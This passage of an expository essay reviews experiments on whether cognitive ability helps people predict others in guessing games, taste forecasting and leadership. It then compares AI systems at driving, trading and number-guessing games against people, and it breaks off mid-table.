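*Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest* (Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues, 2009) found that people with higher cognitive ability make guesses closer to the equilibrium. This doesn't show that they play better, although it is sometimes read that way. If the target is 24, lowering a guess from 50 to 30 improves it, but lowering it from 20 to 0 makes it worse. To judge how well people play, we also need to know how close their guesses are to the target.

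In *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*, Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012) surveyed 422 students at Middlebury College, a selective American college. Each student made one guess in a game where the target was half the average guess. They competed in groups of 20 for a $25 prize, and the winning number was usually about 10. The students also took the three-question reflection test that includes the bat-and-ball problem.

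| Reflection questions answered correctly | Average distance from the winning guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 7.6 |

The pattern was similar when students were grouped by college entrance exam scores. Those in the highest category missed by an average of 8.8, and those in the lowest by 25.0. This is strong evidence against the idea that higher scorers generally guess worse, because the students guessed only once and had no chance to learn from earlier rounds.

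Reasoning too far has only a limited effect on a group's average error. When the winning number is 10, a guess can be at most 10 too low but up to 90 too high. A student who always guessed 0 would have missed by about 10, which is less than the average miss among students who answered two reflection questions correctly. About 10% of the students guessed below 1, and those with perfect reflection scores were more likely to do so than those who got every question wrong. The high scorers as a group still came closest to winning.

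Carpenter and colleagues then looked for the reason by asking another 64 students what they expected others to do. These students chose numbers from 0 to 20, again aiming for half the average. They marked on a graph what they thought each of the 19 other players would guess, and the most accurate prediction won a separate $25 prize. They also solved as many pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test as they could in 12 minutes.

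The average guess was 3.6. The half of the students with higher puzzle scores expected 4.4 on average, and the other half expected 5.8, so the high scorers predicted the crowd better. If anything, they underestimated others' reasoning, which is the opposite of the mistake that would make high scorers do worse. They also used their predictions better. Their guesses were only 0.6 away from the best response to what they expected, compared with nearly 2 for the low scorers.

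To test whether mental capacity caused the difference, the researchers had 54 more students remember a seven-digit number while they played. These students made worse guesses given their own expectations, most often by guessing near the average they expected instead of half of it. They seemed to expect higher guesses from other people too, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = .08). The experiment suggests that mental capacity itself helps people play well, and that its link with success isn't only due to schooling or family background, although holding a number in mind is not the same as being less intelligent.

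### Playing the same opponents ten times

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested whether ability also helps people learn about particular opponents. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question pattern test and split each session into a top half and a bottom half by score. The students played ten rounds in groups of three, with a target of 70% of the average and a $6 prize each round. They knew which half each group member was in and saw everyone's guesses after each round.

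In the first round, high scorers and low scorers guessed nearly the same number on average, 42.9 and 43.6. Over all ten rounds, high scorers in mixed groups earned $3.56 more than low scorers in mixed groups, where the average player earned $20. The gap grew to $0.79 a round by the end, yet the two sets of players' average guesses differed by only 0.4. The high scorers earned more by choosing better numbers for each situation, not by guessing much lower in general.

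Gill and Prowse used a level-k model to estimate how people were reasoning, in which a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round and each higher level multiplies that number by 0.7 once more. In mixed groups, an estimated 60% of high scorers moved up a level during the game, compared with 28% of low scorers.

High scorers also adjusted to their opponents. Their average level was 1.76 in mixed groups and 1.97 in groups of only high scorers. Low scorers did not reason further when they faced abler opponents. They averaged 1.63 among other low scorers and 1.52 in mixed groups. A clever player who can recognise a weaker opponent can stop reasoning sooner, and so may avoid out-thinking the crowd.

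The researchers then used the model to simulate how much players at each level would earn over the last nine rounds.

| Level | Earnings in a group of high scorers | Earnings in a group of low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.83 | $8.41 |
| 1 | $14.00 | $15.22 |
| 2 | $19.14 | $21.03 |
| 3 | $21.96 | $23.53 |
| 4 | $22.59 | $23.18 |

Against low scorers, a level-4 player earns only 35 cents less than a level-3 player, which is the kind of reversal the argument implies. But a level-1 player earns over $8 less than a level-3 player. The average student in every kind of group was below level 2, so most students would have earned more by reasoning further.

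Going low is also less risky in a group of three than in a large crowd, because each guess has a big effect on the average. With a target of 70% of the average, a player who guesses 0 beats two opponents who both guess 50, since the target is then 23.3. In general, 0 wins if the lower of the other two guesses is more than seven-eighths of the higher one. The results from these small groups therefore probably understate how much reasoning too far hurts a player's chances in a newspaper contest.

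Temperament also predicted earnings. In a subgroup of 270 students who took personality questionnaires, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of agreeableness and emotional stability earned about $0.13 more per round. A one standard deviation higher score on the pattern test was worth about $0.11, though that estimate was less certain. Other research has linked agreeableness to being better at inferring what others think and feel, which may be why agreeable people did well in a game that rewards predicting others.

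*On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest* (Schnusenberg and Gallo, 2011), a smaller study of 166 students in Florida, found different results from the Arizona study. Students with higher reflection scores chose lower numbers in the first round but not in later ones. The researchers conclude that anticipating other people depends on experience and not necessarily on cognitive ability. But the students played only three rounds, and the prize was a small improvement in a class grade. The Arizona study also shows that players can make similar guesses on average and still earn different amounts, so similar guesses in the later rounds don't show that ability had stopped helping.

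### Intelligence and judgement

The best evidence that clever players sometimes go too low comes from Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*. They had 141 students at Purdue University play five to ten rounds in fixed groups of three, again with a target of 70% of the average and a $6 prize. Afterwards the students took two eleven-question tests, one of pattern puzzles and one of practical judgement, in which they had to identify effective responses to difficult situations at work. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.34.

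Students who did well on either test tended to guess lower and reason through more steps. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the puzzles went with about 0.29 more steps, and scoring one standard deviation higher on the judgement test went with about 0.15 more. When the researchers included both scores in one analysis, the effect of judgement shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. So people with good judgement seem to reason further mostly because they also tend to be good at abstract reasoning.

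But from the fifth round on, the two abilities had opposite effects on how often people went too low. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each test score when the other score stays the same.

| Choice from the fifth round on | How often players made it | Higher puzzle score | Higher judgement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed 0 | 9% | +5 percentage points (*p* = .059) | −5 percentage points (*p* = .009) |
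| Guessed lower than the best response to the other two guesses | 12% | +3 percentage points (*p* = .020) | −3 percentage points (*p* = .030) |

Gill and colleagues suggest that some able players expected the others' guesses to be lower than they were because they themselves knew that 0 was the equilibrium. People who understand an argument can find it hard to imagine not understanding it. The researchers didn't ask players what they expected, so this explanation is speculative. Some players may instead have chosen 0 because they were bored or wanted the group to reach 0 faster.

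Players with high puzzle scores guessed too low more often, but players with low scores more often guessed much too high. Overall, the abler players' lower guesses were associated with higher earnings, so the study doesn't show that intelligence lowered anyone's winnings. It does suggest that someone can be good at working out a game's logic without being equally good at judging how far others will follow it.

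### When a clever player does worse

Reasoning too far can make clever players do worse on average than ordinary ones only if enough of them do it. Suppose that in the crowd averaging 36, ordinary players all guess 33 and miss by 9. Some clever players guess 0 and miss by 24, and the rest guess 22 and miss by 2. The clever players then do worse on average only if more than 32% of them guess 0. Real ordinary players' guesses are much more scattered. If they missed by 18 on average, more than 73% of the clever players would have to guess 0.

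A reversal in winnings is even harder to produce, because only the closest guess earns the prize. A clever group in which half the members guess 0 and half guess 22 would win far more often than a group whose members all guess 33.

Wrongly assuming that other people reason as far as you do does the most harm when people play only once and get no feedback. Over several rounds, a player who sees that the last average was 36 has good reason not to expect 0 next time, and could copy a less able player who keeps winning. But feedback doesn't always prevent this mistake. The Purdue players saw every guess after each round, and some of the abler ones still guessed too low in the later rounds. By then the averages had fallen so far that 0 may have looked like a natural next step.

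The Middlebury students played only once and got no feedback, yet the more able ones still did better, because most of them did not overestimate the other players. But they were guessing about students at their own selective college, so expecting others to be clever was a fairly small mistake. In Arizona the high scorers faced weaker opponents, but the researchers told them so. Clever people seem most likely to do worse than others when they are used to clever company and make a single guess about the general public, and none of these experiments tested that.

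## Predicting what other people like, know and feel

To guess which film or song other people will like, you usually only need to know what people enjoy, not how far they reason. This is the simplest case in which intelligence is claimed to be a handicap, but most of the evidence on it is indirect. Some studies measure how well people predict tastes and opinions, and others test whether intelligent people understand others better.

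The American radio programme Planet Money ran a version of Keynes's contest, described in NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011). About 12,000 people watched videos of a kitten, a slow loris (a small primate with big eyes) and a baby polar bear. The programme randomly assigned them to two groups, according to NPR's *Our Cute Animal Experiment Explained* (2011). One group chose the animal they found cutest, and the other chose the animal they thought most likely to win the vote. The blog post *Kittens are Cute* (2011) gives the first group's votes.

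| Animal | Voted cutest | Predicted to win |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 50% | 76% |
| Slow loris | 27% | 15% |
| Baby polar bear | 23% | 10% |

People were assigned to the two groups at random, so about half of the second group probably liked the kitten best too. But the kitten got 76% of that group's predictions, so at least half of the people who preferred another animal must have set their own taste aside. One listener, Marla Wood, liked the loris best but chose the kitten because she thought everyone else would.

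This was an easy test, though. *Kittens are Cute* points out that nobody really doubts that kittens are cute, and people had to name only the winner, not its share of the vote. NPR didn't measure anyone's intelligence, so we can't tell whether the 24% who guessed wrong were more or less intelligent than the rest.

### Using yourself as a guide

People often predict others by starting from themselves, a habit called projection. *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005) describes two steps in predicting how someone will act in an emotional situation. You first predict what you would do, then adjust for how you think the other person differs from you.

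How well this works depends on how typical you are. Suppose two people each try to guess a crowd's average ratings of many films. The crowd's averages and each guesser's own ratings all have a standard deviation of 10 points. One guesser has fairly ordinary taste, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the crowd's averages, so they explain 25% of the variation in those averages (0.5 squared). The other has unusual taste, with a correlation of 0.1, which explains only 1%.

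A guesser who knows the average rating for all films can start there and move part of the way towards their own rating. The best fraction to move equals the correlation. The table shows each guesser's typical error in points.

| How far the guess moves towards the guesser's own rating | Ordinary taste | Unusual taste |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A tenth of the way | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Half of the way | 8.7 | 10.7 |
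| All the way | 10.0 | 13.4 |

An unusual person who mistakes their taste for an ordinary one moves their guess halfway toward it and does worse than if they had ignored it. Even without this mistake, their error is 9.9, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary person. This is consistent with Good's result about free information, because the two people have different information. Only the ordinary person's own taste is a useful sample of the crowd's.

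The unusual person can easily make up for this by asking others. If two people with ordinary taste have nothing in common except what they share with the crowd, their average rating correlates at about 0.63 with the crowd's. Using that average would reduce the error to 7.7.

*Constructs across a hierarchical, dimensional model of psychopathology show differential associations* gives some support for the idea that intelligent people are less typical, since it found that more eccentric people had higher general cognitive ability. But eccentricity was also positively, though indirectly, associated with understanding other people.

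Psychologists usually treat projection as a mistake, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. In an example from SPSP, a professional society for personality and social psychologists, 30% of a group of college students believed that technologically advanced aliens exist, and those who did thought about 60% of their peers agreed. Teaching people about this bias or offering them large rewards for accuracy doesn't seem to get rid of it.

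*Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) found that people would often predict less accurately if they projected their own attitudes onto others less. Each participant predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate-school peer or their own spouse. Hoch calculated how much weight participants should have given to their own attitudes, and 65% would have been more accurate if they had projected more. They had trouble finding other useful information about the people they were predicting and using it consistently, so a student's own opinion, though weak evidence, could be a better guide than a vague idea of what consumers want.

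Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 24% of those predicting their spouses and 16% of those predicting their peers. Graduate students are probably cleverer than the average consumer, so predicting consumers is close to the situation in which intelligence is supposed to hurt. But Hoch did not compare the students with less educated people making the same predictions, and ordinary shoppers might make the same mistake if they had to predict the attitudes of graduate students.

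Intelligence could also affect how well people use clues other than their own taste. *Superior pattern detectors efficiently learn activate apply and update social stereotypes* reports that people who are good at spotting patterns more readily learn stereotypes about social groups, but also more readily revise them given new information. A clever person who has met an unrepresentative set of people might therefore start with worse predictions than others but correct them sooner.

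### Knowing more than the people you are predicting

People who know something often find it hard to predict those who don't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured this with company earnings. Fifty-one students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. They earned $1 for every prediction within 10% of the true figure.

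The researchers then showed the same reports to other students, but with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students had to guess the first group's average prediction, so the best strategy was to ignore the extra figure. Camerer and colleagues measured how well they did so with the formula

guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed group's average prediction)

where *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the extra knowledge completely and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody has it. Suppose that the uninformed group predicted $3.40 and the company actually earned $3.66. An informed student with a *w* of 0.5 would guess $3.53.

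One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the mistake can arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, buying another company had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Someone who knows that earnings went up by about 30 cents may see this remark as an obvious clue and expect everyone else to have noticed it, even though a reader who doesn't know the outcome may pay it no special attention.

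The informed students' guesses generally fell between the uninformed group's prediction and the actual earnings. Other students who did not see the 1980 earnings guessed the uninformed group's predictions without this bias, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused it. Telling people the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias.

Trading reduced the bias. In two further groups of nine, informed students bought and sold assets that paid an amount equal to the uninformed group's prediction. Their bias was about half that of students who guessed alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and trades, which may have helped correct the others.

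Camerer and colleagues think the same problem could affect people who predict the public's taste for a living. Wine experts taste the wine, and cinema owners see films before they open. If they assume that customers can recognise quality as well as they can, they will price good products too high and bad ones too low.

The experiment varied people's knowledge but not their intelligence. Intelligent people often know more, so they may have more knowledge to set aside. They may also be better at setting it aside, but Camerer and colleagues did not test this. The clever Purdue students who guessed too low in the number game may have had similar trouble setting aside what they knew.

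*Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* found that knowing a person well could make predictions less accurate when people had been told about that person's attitudes to particular products. They took in this information but did not use it. Again, the disadvantage came from what people already knew or thought they knew, and it could affect anyone in a long marriage.

### Reading faces, voices and behaviour

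If intelligent people generally understood others less well, they should do worse on tests of reading emotions and intentions. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2010) combined 38 samples, totalling 2,988 participants. Participants saw photographs or videos of strangers, or heard their voices, and judged things such as their emotions, personality or intended meaning. Researchers checked these judgements against, for example, the strangers' measured traits or the emotions that actors were trying to express.

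Across 38 samples, more intelligent people were better at reading others, with an average correlation of .19 (95% confidence interval .16 to .23). Only three samples had a negative correlation, the strongest being −.12. The advantage is small. If two people differ by 15 IQ points, the more intelligent one would read others better about 55% of the time.

Selective publication probably does not explain the result. Murphy and Hall found no statistical sign of it, and many researchers who developed these tests had a reason to prefer low correlations, because they wanted to show that their test measured something other than intelligence. The correlation was .10 in the 12 samples that used one popular test and .21 in the other 26. In that test, people watch or hear short clips of a woman and choose between two descriptions of what she is doing or feeling.

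Later research supports this. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, another meta-analysis, found correlations of .22 to .30 between social intelligence and abilities that don't involve people. In *Theory of Mind and Psychosocial Characteristics in Older Men*, 90 healthy older men took a test of how well they could tell when someone had made a social slip. Those who had scored higher on intelligence tests as children did better.

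These results make a general handicap unlikely, but none of the tests measured how well people predict what the public would enjoy. Someone can recognise that a stranger is sad without knowing which songs the stranger likes. The correlations also describe only straight-line relations, so they could fail to show a decline in performance among a small number of exceptionally intelligent people.

Some people are better than others at working out what people think and feel, but having a reason to make the effort may matter more. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* compares the task to memorising phone numbers in this respect. A brilliant person with no interest in popular films might predict their success badly but still be able to learn.

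### Predicting how people in general behave

To predict a crowd, you need to know how people typically behave rather than how to read one person's face. In 2018, the psychologists Anton Gollwitzer and John Bargh tested this knowledge in six studies with 1,143 participants. According to Neuroscience News, they asked questions such as whether people work harder alone or in groups, and whether taking out your anger on a stuffed doll makes you feel better. Research suggests that people on average work harder alone and that attacking the doll doesn't help.

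People answered more accurately if they had higher cognitive ability, enjoyed thinking about complex problems, or were introverted or lonely. Gollwitzer suggests that introverted and lonely people may spend more time observing others or be less prone to wishful thinking. Gollwitzer and Bargh found that the skill was distinct from general test-taking skills and from an intuitive understanding of physics, though intelligent people might simply have read more psychology.

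Al Droubi and Abuhayyeh (2020), in *Social psychological skill in a cross-cultural setting*, found a similar result among 605 medical and dentistry students in Jordan. Students who solved the bat-and-ball problem scored 12.75 out of 20 on average, compared with 11.89 for those who didn't. The difference, about 0.37 standard deviations, was very unlikely to be due to chance. But one puzzle is a crude measure of ability, and the students who solved it may just have been paying more attention.

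The Jordanian students also predicted what would happen in an experiment like Solomon Asch's, in which people feel pressure to agree with a group that is obviously wrong. While 77% thought most people would go along with the group, only 18% thought they would themselves, so at least 59% expected most people to act differently from them. They were right about other people, since many participants did conform in Asch's experiments, but some were probably wrong about themselves. So people don't always project, and may even exaggerate how different they are from everyone else.

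### Leaders who are too clever for their group

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from a different task, impressing the people you work with. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers, mostly at multinational companies. About eight people, including subordinates, colleagues and the manager's boss, rated each manager anonymously. The main analysis covers the 171 managers who took a 12-minute intelligence test.

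Antonakis and colleagues found that ratings of good leadership, such as inspiring people and helping them reach goals, rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership, after adjustment for personality, age, sex, company, country and year. They also expected ratings of bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, to be lowest at a moderately high IQ, but found no clear relation.

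The researchers had predicted a peak from a theory that Simonton proposed in 1985. A leader gains influence by solving problems better than others, but people may not understand someone who is far cleverer than they are. In the theory, group members can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation above them. Members who are cleverer than the leader may criticise or challenge the leader. The best position is the one that maximises

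(share of the group who are less clever but can follow) − (share who are cleverer)

The table shows the result for a group whose IQs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Leader's IQ compared with the group's average | Less clever but can follow | Cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 9 points higher | 38% | 27% | 11 |
| 15 points higher | 34% | 16% | 18 |
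| 18 points higher | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 36 points higher | 7% | 1% | 6 |

The best IQ for a leader is about 18 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the group's average, so a leader who is too clever for one team might suit a cleverer one. Simonton expected the best gap to be smaller when the group mainly wants emotional support and larger when it mainly wants to get a task done. If everyone could understand the leader and only problem-solving mattered, more intelligence would never hurt, although each extra point would help less than the last.

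Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, which put the predicted peak at 124. The observed peak was 120, and the difference could be due to chance. But they based the 106 on typical scores for office workers and did not test the subordinates, so they could not check whether the best IQ for a manager changes with the group's average.

The evidence for the fall is also weaker than the evidence for the rise. The managers had an average IQ of about 111 and a standard deviation of about 12. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 were above the peak, and about 10 were above 130. The researchers calculated the downward slope from a curve fitted to all the managers, which is weaker evidence than a separate line fitted only to those above the peak. However, they checked that unusual scores were not responsible for the fall,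 and the curve remained when they left out one possible outlier.

Even if the fall is real, it may not mean that very intelligent managers are bad at predicting people. Simonton's theory assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, because that might sound condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. A leader could know that the group is lost and still explain things badly, or might not notice, which would be the curse of knowledge. We can't tell which is true from the ratings, because nobody asked the managers what they thought their colleagues understood or wanted.

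The ratings also measure how leaders seem to others, which can differ from how well they do the job. Antonakis and colleagues cite research on American presidents in which estimates of a president's intelligence correlated at .55 with historians' ratings of performance, but the brightest presidents tended to win their elections by the narrowest margins.

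## Artificial systems at the same tasks

People differ too little in intelligence for any of these studies to show what a much larger difference would do. Artificial systems cover a wider range. Within a few years, language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) went from failing at school mathematics to solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

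Artificial systems haven't improved evenly across tasks. In an essay that Asia Times reprinted in July 2026, Noahpinion remarks that few people expected AI to threaten the jobs of mathematicians before those of truck drivers. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, while slightly more people were driving long-distance trucks than a decade earlier. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities, but specialised systems drove them, not the general-purpose models that were solving mathematical problems.

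### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) restates his point that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and moving around, are some of the hardest to reproduce in AI. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done algebra for only a few thousand. We don't think of seeing as difficult because our brains do most of it without our noticing.

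Moravec's observation suggests a reason why IQ might matter little to driving even though driving is hard. Driving requires a very high minimum of visual ability, such as being able to pick out a cyclist at dusk, but nearly every adult has it. IQ tests mostly measure other things, and the remaining differences in visual ability between people may not matter much. A machine starts without that ability, so most of the work of automating driving is reaching the minimum.

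### What else changes between models

Comparing newer and older models doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because companies usually change a model's size, training data, tools and reasoning time together, and any of these could explain why the newer one does better. A model may do well at a guessing game because its training data included descriptions of the original experiments, or at trading because the data included the prices. It may also do badly at a task because it had too little training on it, just as a brilliant adult who has never driven may drive badly.

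Comparisons are more informative when fewer things differ, such as between two sizes of one model, or between the same model with and without time to reason. These comparisons come closer to holding other things equal, as the definition of the return to intelligence requires, but they still cover only one kind of system.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their number of crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places.

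| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the crash counts, so the comparison could still be unfair. Waymo takes the human figures from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because people don't report about a third of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night. Its method comes from published research such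 as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found much the same. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police.

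The 68% depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Companies had to report even trivial bumps until a rule change in 2025, so the researchers kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered from all companies. Only 64 of the crashes they kept involved a driverless Waymo, too few for reliable comparisons between cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was smallest, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

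### Attention, sensors or intelligence

Driverless cars don't drink, get tired or look at their phones. Nobody knows how much of Waymo's advantage comes from this, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Without that number, Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers.

Suppose, for illustration, that people are drunk, exhausted or distracted for 20% of the miles they drive, and crash ten times as often per mile during those miles. A driver who was always attentive would then have 64% fewer crashes than average. For attention alone to explain an 82% reduction, people would have to crash about 24 times as often during those miles. The rest of Waymo's advantage could come from sensors that watch every direction at once, faster reactions, or more cautious driving.

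Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers, and 15 between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404. Alcohol, speeding and sleepiness often cause single-vehicle crashes, and good all-round vision should help to prevent crashes at intersections. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 compared with 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so other people's driving limits how far its figures can fall. A car waiting at a red light, for example, can do little about someone who fails to stop behind it.

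Even so, average human drivers are clearly not close to the best possible performance, though Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are close to it at many other tasks. Waymo's cars avoid about 19 out of 20 of the serious-injury crashes that people have in these places. People have about one such crash per 4.8 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one every 480 years on average, which is why nearly everyone seems to drive almost perfectly. Waymo's system is built for driving, so human drivers' worse record does not seem to come from a lack of general intelligence.

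### General-purpose models at the wheel

In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could drive a real car. They used cones to mark out a 127-metre course with three turns in a parking lot. A sixteen-year-old could drive it in well under a minute. Each model received camera images from a Toyota Corolla and chose how far to turn the wheel, how fast to go and for how long. The car carried out each command while the model worked out the next, and a human driver kept a foot over the brake. The models had up to three attempts in the same conversation, so they could learn from their mistakes.

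| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Median time to choose a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% of course | 100% | not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Astra reached the finish in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones they should be on. Slow thinking also caused trouble, because the car typically moved about 4 metres between the camera image Astra was responding to and the moment its commands took effect.

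The models described their mistakes well but often repeated them. After two failures, Sol wrote that it would ignore the colours of the cones, then drove to almost the same place again. Grok planned to send each new command before the last one ran out, but sent every one too late.

Astra and Sol come from the same company and ran in the same software, but Astra, the newer model, did far better. General ability may therefore help a machine that is still near the minimum needed to drive, even if it adds little for people who are well above that minimum. But each model had only one series of attempts, and Astra may simply have better vision. The test was also harder than driving is for a person in the driver's seat, because the car could not turn sharply and the instructions understated how fast it turned by more than half.

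### Language models as traders

Traders' results are much noisier than crash rates. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models simulated portfolios to trade at live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. One portfolio could hold 15 American stocks and cash. The other held bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, on questions such as whether the United States would enter a recession that year. No model could have remembered the answers, because the events had not happened yet.

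Yu and colleagues compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The scores had a correlation of 0.054 with returns on shares and −0.38 with returns from betting on events on Polymarket. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that general ability didn't help models choose shares and made them worse at betting on events.

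But 21 models are too few to establish either conclusion. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.39 to 0.47 for shares and from −0.70 to 0.06 for Polymarket. General ability could therefore be quite useful in the stock market, and it could be unrelated to Polymarket returns. LMArena is also a rough measure of intelligence, since people may vote for a pleasant answer over a clever one.

Fifty days is also a short time. The best model in the stock market, GPT-4.1, gained 6.25%, and the worst gained 1.78%. Portfolios this volatile typically move up or down by about 4.6% over 50 days, slightly more than the gap between these two models. The models held many of the same shares, so chance moved their returns partly together. GPT-4.1 also traded on Polymarket, where it lost 34%.

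Yu and colleagues suggest that models designed to reason at length adjust their portfolios too much. In their closest comparison, between two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 of the same size, the version that reasons before answering gained 1.8% on shares, compared with 3.5% for the other, and lost slightly more on Polymarket. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came second of the 21 models in the stock market. *StockBench* (2025), which used prices from March to July 2025, found that models that do well on written finance questions don't necessarily trade well.

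Researchers can get longer records by having models trade through historical periods. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports 91 such runs with six small and mid-sized models, covering the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to broad types of share, such as fast-growing companies.

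No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year (95% confidence interval −4.7% to 0.1%). The models' trades did about as well as versions in which Wang replaced each share with a random one from the same industry. The models also traded badly in the 2020 crash, with an average of 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

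The more capable models showed little sign of choosing better shares. When Wang hid the names and dates, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had an average alpha of about 0.6% a year across the three periods, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.6% but above those of the other four commercial models. These differences are almost certainly luck, because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and Llama made at most 20 trades in a run.

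These tests could easily miss a modest benefit. An estimate of alpha from one year of trading has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. High-scoring Finnish investors earned 2.2% a year more than low scorers, and researchers would need about 84 years of trading by one model to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage that size. Wang also didn't test the strongest models of 2026. Even a very capable model might not show an advantage if anyone can use it, because rivals could make the same trades and eliminate the profits.

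Testing a model on past events can also make it look better than it is, because it may remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during short periods of 2022. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. In this case memory didn't improve Luna's forecasts, since they were no better when it knew the companies' names.

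Errors in the timing of news can also make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when each headline was matched to that day's closing price, but many headlines came out after the market closed. With the actual publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

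### Guessing numbers against people

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues tested whether language models overestimate how much people reason. They had five models from 2024 and 2025 play the game in which the guess closest to a set fraction of the average wins: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played 50 times in each of 16 situations copied from experiments with people, including Nagel's. In the instructions, the researchers described the opponents and told the model that it was as intelligent and knowledgeable as those opponents.

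The models adjusted to their opponents. All five guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against people who scored high on the reflection test than against people who scored low.

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that the models often play "too smart" and lose. The models usually guessed lower than people had, but the winning number is also lower than people's average guess, so a model can guess lower than people and still guess too high to win. The next table compares the models' average guesses with the number that would have won among the people in the original experiments.

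| Opponents and target | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
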